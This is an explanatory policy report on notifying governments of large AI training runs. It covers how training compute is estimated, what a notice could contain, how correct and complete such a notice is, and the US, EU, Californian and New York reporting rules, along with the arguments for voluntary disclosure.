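# Voluntary notification of large AI training runs and who should receive the notifications

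## What a training-run notification says and what verification needs

In a training-run notification, an AI developer tells an outside body that it plans, is carrying out or has finished a very large training run. A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. A very large one can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it ends before the model is released to the public. Belfield (2025) writes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that governments used to learn of a powerful new model only when the company announced it in a blog post. Notice before the run gives them time to prepare tests and help protect the computing site against theft and sabotage.

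A developer can give notice of a training run voluntarily or because a law requires it. Both practices are new, and people disagree about whether voluntary notice helps anyone verify what a developer is training. Verifying means checking the developer's statement, or its silence, against evidence the developer does not control. People also disagree about whether a civilian regulator, a national security agency, or the developers' own safety teams and joint bodies should run the channel and read the notices. Both disagreements depend partly on what a notice contains.

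### The size of a run, worked out in advance

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, so the size of a training run is measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. Laws and voluntary commitments set thresholds for this total, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, using it as a rough proxy for how capable the finished model will be.

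For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to correct the parameters. In each layer, it computes corrections for the layer's own parameters and errors to pass to the layer before, and each of these takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The two passes together therefore take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone, or 6 FLOP. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses the same three-to-one ratio in its estimates.

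For a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above 10^25 and below 10^26. The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs fewer operations than the rule gives.

The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times the share of that peak they reach. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At about 40% of peak, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 50,000 such chips do 2 × 10^19. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The 300-billion-parameter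 model would need about 21 days on the same cluster. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), a news report, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP but gives no basis for the figure. If that figure is right, the 50,000 chips would need about 19 months for one such run, and a developer who wanted to finish much sooner would need many more chips or faster ones.

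Before a large training run begins, the developer has to settle the size of the model, the amount of data and the weeks of machine time, and any two of these roughly determine the third. For this reason, the European Commission expects a developer to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Commission is reviewing, the developer has at most two weeks to notify. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that only a handful of companies could carry out the largest runs, once or twice a year.

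The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way in the estimate, so an honest estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25. This margin makes little difference for a run that size, but it matters near a threshold. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith may end up above 10^25, which is why the Commission also wants developers to keep counting during the run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defends the use of estimates on practical grounds, but adds that regulators can require developers to document how they arrived at them, to make them harder to game.

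*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that there was no standard method for counting training compute. It argued for counting only pre-training, partly because later training used so little compute by comparison at the time. The Commission, by contrast, also counts fine-tuning (further training that specialises or improves the model) and the compute used to generate private artificial training data, including data the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days and report different totals under different rules, so a FLOP figure means little unless the counting method is reported with it.

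### A sample notice

Belfield lists what a company could share before a run. The notice below follows that list for an invented developer, Company A, and the 300-billion-parameter model.

| Item | Sample entry | When Company A knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Company A trains the model and will own it; a named officer answers questions | Before |
| Where | One data centre with 50,000 H100 chips, owned by a cloud firm | Before |
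| How much compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens | Estimate before, running count during, final figure after |
| Start and end | 1 March to 22 March 2027 | Planned dates before, true end date after |
| Purpose and data | General-purpose language model; text and code, no biological sequence data | Before, with any changes during |
| Expected capability | Better than the company's last model at programming; below its own danger threshold for biology | Forecast before, first signs during, test results after |
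| Security | Who may enter the site and how the company guards the finished parameters against theft | Plan before, breaches during or after |
| Testing | Two outside groups, six weeks each | Plan before, findings after |

A recipient would most like to know how capable and how dangerous the model is, but on the day the notice goes out, the company can only forecast this. Belfield concedes that training brings surprises and therefore wants the company to explain in advance how it will watch for them. The most reliable entries in the notice are those on location, owner and computing time.

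Belfield proposes that companies publish an assurance that their security meets the standard they promised, but give the details only to a trusted body such as the home government. Dates and compute are also sensitive, because a rival could use them to work out release plans and costs. He thinks the paperwork is a small burden, because a company about to spend that much on a run already has all the information on the list.

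Real notices can contain much less information. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, the European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. That list doesn't include location or security. Toner and Fist, writing up a series of expert workshops in 2023, described a fuller register in which developers would enter planned or completed models, with their compute, data, design, test results and security practices. An entry for a completed model can include measured results, but it arrives too late for anyone to prepare for the run.

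### Training notices, release notices, test access and incident reports

Notice of a training run is different from notice of a release, though debates about AI oversight often treat these and other kinds of disclosure as one. The first concerns a computation, while the second concerns a product and may come months after the run, or never if the developer keeps the model for its own use. The European duty to notify combines elements of both. Compute triggers it, and it can fall due before training starts, but it binds companies that bring models to the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". A very large run can therefore fall outside the duty if the resulting model stays out of that market.

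Access for testing lets outside evaluators use the model, and sometimes examine its parameters, to find out for themselves what it does. Their results are better evidence of its capabilities than any forecast in a notice. But testing reveals little about how much compute went into the model, and nothing about other models the developer has not shown them.

Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, such as theft of a model's parameters or serious harm to users. A developer could therefore report every incident and never mention a training run that went smoothly.

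The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list model notifications, serious-incident reports and safety documents as separate submissions. A law can require some kinds of submission and not others. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a draft US bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require public reports on new models, regular review by outside evaluators and reports of major safety incidents. The law firm's summary lists no requirement to give notice of a planned training run.

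### Choice, promise and law

The same notice can be voluntary, politically binding or legally required. It is voluntary when the developer decides whether to send it and may stop at any time. It is politically binding when a government or company has publicly promised it and would lose reputation and goodwill by breaking the promise, though no court will enforce it. It is legally required when an authority can punish a failure to send it, as the Commission can by fining the company.

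The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, fall between the first two. Companies joined voluntarily, but their promise was public once they had joined. They promised to assess risks "before and during training", where appropriate, and to share details unsuitable for publication with trusted bodies, including home governments. The passages Belfield quotes contain no explicit promise to announce each run. In his list, he proposes what the general wording should mean.

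A legal requirement changes how likely a developer is to send a notice and what it risks by lying, but it doesn't change the evidence the notice contains. A false compute figure is no easier to detect from the notice itself when the notice is compulsory than when it is voluntary.

### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspection has the clearest vocabulary for what is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives declarations of nuclear material from states and has "the right and the obligation to verify the correctness and completeness" of them (IAEA, 2013). A declaration is correct if what it contains is true and complete if it leaves nothing out. According to IAEA training slides, checking correctness shows that a state has not diverted the material it declared, and checking completeness shows that it has no undeclared material, so a state can pass the first check and still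 fail the second. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify both properties, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021).

For training runs, correctness means that Company A's run has the size, location, dates and purpose stated in the notice. Completeness means that neither Company A nor any other developer in the scheme has an undeclared run above the threshold. Governments want assurance of completeness at least as much as of correctness. They want to know, as Belfield puts it in the 2024 paper, that no "insecure, unsafe, secret" runs take place without their knowledge.

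The notice allows one check on its correctness. Belfield points out that duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent with one another, and that a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. This will catch careless errors, but not a developer that does the same arithmetic and declares false figures that match. Suppose Company A runs all 50,000 chips for 58 days and spends 10^26 FLOP, but declares only 18,000 chips for the same period. The declared chips and days imply 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what training a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens requires. The declared figures are consistent, but the true run is almost three times as large. To discover this, the recipient needs evidence from outside the notice, such as the cloud firm's records or a count of the chips.

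Completeness is harder still to verify, because there may be no document to examine. A recipient that receives no notice from a developer cannot tell whether the developer has no large run or has an undeclared one. Even a truthful notice leaves most of the machine time unexplained. Over a full year the 50,000 chips could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run in the sample notice accounts for less than 6% of that. The rest may go to serving customers and to small experiments, or to a second run several times larger than the declared one.

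An account of everything the chips did would narrow the gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total compute sets an upper limit on any single job, so a developer whose total stays under the threshold cannot have hidden a run above it on those machines. If the total is higher, someone has to account for the compute outside the notified runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing by workload, in chip-hours. Such a log covers far more than a notice does, but it is still the company's own record, and they argue that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. Nuclear inspectors met the same difficulty. An article in the IAEA's bulletin concluded that the completeness problem cannot be dealt with effectively "without a high level of co-operation with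 the State", whose own declaration is in doubt.

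## The reporting duties and voluntary channels that exist

Whether a developer must report a large training run depends on where it sells its models. From early 2024 until January 2025, the US government required companies to report such runs, but it has not done so since. European Union law can require notification before training starts, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. US state laws and voluntary channels mostly cover the release and risks of finished models, and incidents involving them.

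| Instrument | Who reports | What and when | Recipient | Penalty | Notice of a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Companies developing or planning models above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Planned and ongoing training, security, test results, clusters; on an ongoing basis | US Commerce Department | Court order; fine or prison for wilful refusal | Yes |
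| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024, never adopted) | US persons and companies above similar thresholds | Runs under way or planned within six months; every quarter | US Commerce Department | As above | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Companies bringing models above 10^25 FLOP to the EU market | That the model meets the threshold; within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, as part of notifying the model |
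| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework; report at release; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The public; California Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incidents within 72 hours | The public; state authorities | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | No |
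| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developers that sign | Access to major new models, before and after release | CAISI | None | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers that choose to take part | Whether a model "under development" qualifies; access up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Several federal agencies | None | Not as such |
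| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | An overseer of the president's choosing | None | No |

### The American duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The term covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training and how they protected the training process against attack. They also had to report who held the finished parameters and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

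The order set temporary thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own. The wording was slightly awkward, because the thresholds applied to a model that "was trained" with that much compute, while the reporting duty also covered training that had not yet happened.

Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, if its machines sat in one data centre with fast connections between them. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100 chips at peak speed to reach that threshold, or fewer if they used less precise numbers. Company A's 50,000 chips, in the sample notice above, would fall well short, yet they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. For a run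 on a cluster of that size, the government would have depended entirely on the developer's own notice. The run in the sample notice was smaller and would have triggered neither duty.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, rather than developers, to report any foreign customer that used their machines for a training run above the threshold. The report had to identify the customer and disclose the existence of the run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to give the same information to the American provider. This part of the order relied on the president's emergency powers over malicious cyber activity and didn't cover domestic customers.

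The duty on American companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure industry can supply the national defence. This was an unusual basis for a rule about AI safety. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department reasoned that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies could produce advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The government also had to prepare defence suppliers for adversaries with such models.

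The reporting scheme consisted of written answers, but the Act also lets the government demand records, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Officials who doubted a notice could have used these powers to check it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put the duty into practice on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The answers were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many runs the companies declared or how accurate their plans turned out to be.

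### The quarterly notices that never began

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reports. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have emailed the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned one in the following six months. The same email would have covered new clusters above the size limit. BIS would then have sent questions about training plans, security, ownership of the parameters and test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

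The six-month horizon meant that BIS would usually have heard of a run well before it started. Company A's run in March 2027 would have been reported in the email of 15 January, had it been large enough. But a run started at short notice could still have finished before BIS was notified. If a company decided on 20 January to start a run of 10^26 FLOP that day on 50,000 H100 chips, the run would end around 19 March, almost four weeks before the next email was due. Few companies could start a run that quickly, since they have to arrange the chips and data in advance, but one that already had a large cluster could switch it over from another job.

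Under the BIS rule, a company that had notified BIS of a run or cluster and then had nothing more to declare would also have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. Such a confirmation is more useful than silence, because investigators who later found an undeclared run could hold the false statement against the company. But the requirement would have applied only to companies that had already notified BIS of something, so a developer that had never done so could have stayed silent.

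The proposal applied to American citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the country and organisations formed under American law, potentially including universities, and their foreign branches. But BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds. It estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

The draft raised the minimum connection speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but gave no rule for adding up the compute used in several stages. A developer could have pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then used another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its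 own outputs. The total would have exceeded the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage did on its own.

The bureau's existing survey rules gave some idea of the penalties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply*, BIS can subpoena someone who ignores a survey, and the government can then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The law firm Hinckley Allen's note on the proposal, *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, warned of civil and criminal penalties. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford such a run, but the possibility of prison would probably have mattered more to the people who prepared the answers.

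Some commenters wanted the proposal to go further. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. He welcomed the rule as a first step but wanted BIS to have evidence that did not come from the developer's management. He proposed a national registry of large groups of advanced chips, with chip-makers reporting big purchases and data centres reporting what they held. He also proposed a confidential line to the bureau for staff at AI companies and, later, security features in the chips as another check on where they were and how developers used them. He thought three months was too long to wait for news of an unexpected dangerous capability, and suggested one week.

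BIS never got to decide on these suggestions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty on developers stopped at once, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Because the duty rested on a presidential order, the next president could end it by signing another. The quarterly rule would have become section 702.7 of the regulations on industrial surveys, but that part ends at section 702.6 in a July 2026 copy of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

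### The European duty to notify

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets the European duty in legislation, so no single official can revoke it. Article 51 defines a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The two-stage model that the American draft might not have covered would therefore count here as a single model of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

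Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can arise during a training run because, as the preamble to the Act explains, developers reserve computing power in advance and so can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, described above, developers should make an estimate even earlier, before the large pre-training run begins.

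Company A's 50,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day of its 21-day run. If the two weeks began only then, the notice would be due on about day 20, too late to help anyone prepare. The Commission could have the notice before the run started if the two weeks began with the company's estimate instead. A company that wants to delay has a reason to be vague about when it first "knew", so it matters that the Commission has told companies when to make their estimate.

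A developer can argue in its notice that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. If a developer sends no notice but the Commission learns of a qualifying model in some other way, it can still place the model in the class. An independent scientific panel can alert it to such models. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class, although it may leave out trade secrets. The public can therefore learn that a model exists and is classed as posing a systemic risk, but not necessarily when or where the developer trained it.

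These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since then, a company that intentionally or negligently breaks them has faced a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, far above any fine in the American scheme. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

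Many companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's safety requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, while Meta has declined. The duty to notify comes from the Act, so it applies whether or not a company signs. A company that doesn't sign must still show how it meets the safety requirements, and the Commission may ask it more questions. The Code adds deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious security breach in which someone steals the model's parameters.

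The European notice comes closest to a general duty to announce large training runs, but it may not cover a run whose model never reaches the EU market.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 extends to unreleased models. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP or has begun to. A company can therefore be covered from the day it starts such a run, but Kodama and Chen describe no duty to tell the state that the run has started.

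A large developer (one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its models' parameters. The law also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers must report safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

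Large developers must also send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is the closest the law comes to requiring notice of a training run. If a company trains a model and gives it only to its own researchers, the state may first learn of the model from this summary. However, the summary comes after training, and the duty as Kodama and Chen quote it does not require the company to report the run's date, location or compute.

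SB 53 could still make a promise to announce runs enforceable. A large developer must comply with its own published framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to notify a named body before every run above a certain size, failing to do so would break the law. The company could later change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons. Because the framework is enforceable, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep such a promise out of it.

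SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. An employee who knows about an unannounced training run would have no violation to report, because the law does not require the company to announce it. That would change if the company had promised in its framework to announce such runs, or had made false public statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks, but Kodama and Chen otherwise consider it quite similar to the Californian law. If they are right, New York will also receive reports of incidents and risks but have no right to advance notice of training. Developers must also register with the state, starting in November 2026 according to WXXI News, a public broadcaster in Rochester. The register gives the state someone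 to contact but does not record what each company is training.

### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

The remaining federal channels are voluntary. The oldest is with CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI widened the programme in May 2026. The original agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for making the results public.

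A developer that hands over a model for testing reveals that it has trained one, but only after most of the training is over and at a time it agreed on with the testers.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a second channel. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a secret set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models reach that level.

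In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under section 3(b), a developer could work with the government to find out whether a model "under development" counts as covered. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government could also choose those partners together, for example from companies that run critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

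The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often count them back from public release, which can come later. Even so, the government gets access late compared with a notice of training. For example, a developer might start a 58-day run on 1 January 2027 and plan to give the finished model to its trusted partners on 1 June. The government's access would then begin on about 2 May at the earliest, four months after the run started and two months after it ended.

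The words "under development" could allow a developer to approach the government during training, or even before, and describe what it expected the model to do. But the order selects models by their cyber capability, which testers can measure only once there is a model to test. Section 3 contains no compute threshold and does not mention training runs. A developer could take part fully without ever announcing a run, by submitting each strong model shortly before the first partners received it.

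The Congressional Research Service calls the arrangement a "voluntary notification and review window". It warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days are too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become targets. A company deciding whether to announce its training runs in advance would also worry about this.

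Officials finished the framework on time, but the public has not been able to read it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in early August that a White House official had confirmed its completion but gave no details. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios' reporting, added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The criteria for covered models would go only to the developers and researchers who needed them. However, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The two accounts are compatible if the companies saw a draft but not the final version.

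More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that neither the government nor the companies were required to publish the results of a review, or even say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its new model, Astra, and called the process productive. His statement is evidence that at least one leading developer used the channel, but it does not show what OpenAI disclosed about the training. If another developer did not take part, the public would have no way of knowing.

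On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor with good access might well see records of training runs, but the reported terms include no promise to tell the government about a run before it starts or afterwards.

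Under their published or reported terms, none of these voluntary channels collects notifications about training runs themselves. The companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 did not explicitly promise to announce each run either. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 might provide for such notifications. If it does, nobody outside the government and the participating companies can rely on it, because they do not know what a developer is supposed to report or when.

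### Bills before Congress

Congress could restore a federal reporting duty on a firmer basis than an executive order. The leading candidate in 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a summary from a policy-tracking company, says the bill centres on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to check their safety work continuously. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and receive the incident reports, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too.

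Restrepo lists no duty to give notice before training. The bill uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers, as SB 53 does, and then regulates how they manage risk. The outside organisations could come across an undisclosed run during their checks, and the under secretary might use the rule-making power to require more, but both depend on decisions made after the law passes.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2026 discussion draft of that proposal as covering transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing of frontier models. Its description doesn't mention announcing a training run in advance either. Anthropic's draft bill similarly emphasizes models, outside review and incidents.

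The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for all of this. Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting, and it would require disclosure and audits when a company practises recursive self-improvement (having AI systems do most of the work of building their successors).

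The disclosure requirement might give the government some information about training, since a developer can hardly describe how AI systems build its next model without describing how it trains that model. The final text will determine whether the government gets this information before or after a run. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. They would then have majorities in both chambers but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate). A compulsory duty would therefore need either President Trump's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes.

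## Three views of what voluntary notification can achieve

The US government has no right to advance notice of a training run, so it depends on developers choosing to give it. People who want more oversight of AI disagree about what voluntary notice is worth. Some see it as a useful start, because it sets up a working reporting channel before governments can agree on a law or a treaty. Others think notice has to be a legal duty, because the developers with the most to hide will not volunteer. A third group trusts only independent monitoring of chips and data centres, and would use notices mainly to decide where to look.

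### Voluntary notice as a first step

The case for voluntary notification draws on Cold War diplomacy. Rival states that would not give up weapons still set up crisis hotlines and invited each other's observers to military exercises. These steps, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, reduce each side's uncertainty about the other without taking away any capability.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on which measures of this kind would suit large AI models. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society took part. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list what the participants came up with:

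- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and test results
- watermarks and other marks that show where a piece of content came from
- joint red-team tests and table-top exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

The list does not include notice of a planned training run. System cards come closest, but developers normally publish them with the finished model. The workshop therefore supports voluntary notice only indirectly, through its general argument for voluntary measures.

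That argument starts from two problems: states know too little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and misreadings have led to crises neither side wanted. A treaty could help, but treaties take long bargaining among many parties, and a government that signs one stakes its credibility on it. A voluntary measure needs fewer parties, who can change it or drop it. Shoker and colleagues think this flexibility suits AI especially well, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a loose measure can become more specific as they learn. Following Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military uses of AI, they also argue that such measures can "start small" and grow into formal rules.

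For example, Company A could send its sample notice for a training run to a recipient in February 2027 and a final compute count in April. The recipient would learn how far off the estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP was, which entries the company had filled in vaguely, and whom to call with questions. Disagreements over how to count compute would come up before anyone faced a fine over them. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently expected some first attempts to go wrong, since its 2024 draft gave companies time to correct their answers. A few years of voluntary practice would give the drafters of a later law a form that people already knew how to fill in.

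Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way a voluntary practice could spread from one company to the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". In September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment, and the White House accord later that month encouraged similar steps across the industry.

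The practice of giving notice of training runs would spread less easily through reputation. Recruits and customers can admire a company for giving outsiders access, but they would never see a confidential notice to a government office, so the company would get little credit for sending it.

Anthropic partly announced a training run in the same essay. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, the company has moved the pre-training of its next leading model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's security and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Readers of the essay learned roughly when a very large run would begin, but the report mentions no compute, site or end date. Amodei also had a good reason to publish the delay, since it showed his company being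 careful.

The workshop's reasoning is also weaker for training runs. Shoker and colleagues are hopeful about cooperation partly because safety research is separate from performance research, so companies can share tests and safeguards without helping a rival build a better model, and they often do. A training notice is mostly about performance, since it covers how much compute a run will use, on how many chips, and by what date. It is therefore one of the disclosures that Shoker and colleagues expect states to resist, those requiring "too much transparency into national capabilities".

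The closest Cold War precedent they mention was also mandatory. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe required states to exchange data on troop movements, which is more like giving notice of a training run than a hotline is.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a more ambitious argument for voluntary disclosure. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can keep quiet but cannot get away with lying. Buyers know this, so they take silence as a bad sign. Under these conditions, sellers reveal nearly everything, even if no law requires it.

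The same reasoning can apply to training runs. Suppose the recipient knows that five developers each have a large run under way. If it had all the facts, it would score the runs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for how worrying they are. Every developer wants a low score, because a high one brings scrutiny and delay. The recipient gives each silent developer the average score of the silent group.

| Still silent | Score the recipient gives each of them | Who does better by speaking |
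|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 20 and 40 |
| 60, 80, 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 80, 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | Nobody, since silence now reveals the score |

The developers with the safest runs report their scores first, to separate themselves from the rest. The average for the others then gets worse, which gives the next developer a reason to report. This continues until the recipient knows all five scores.

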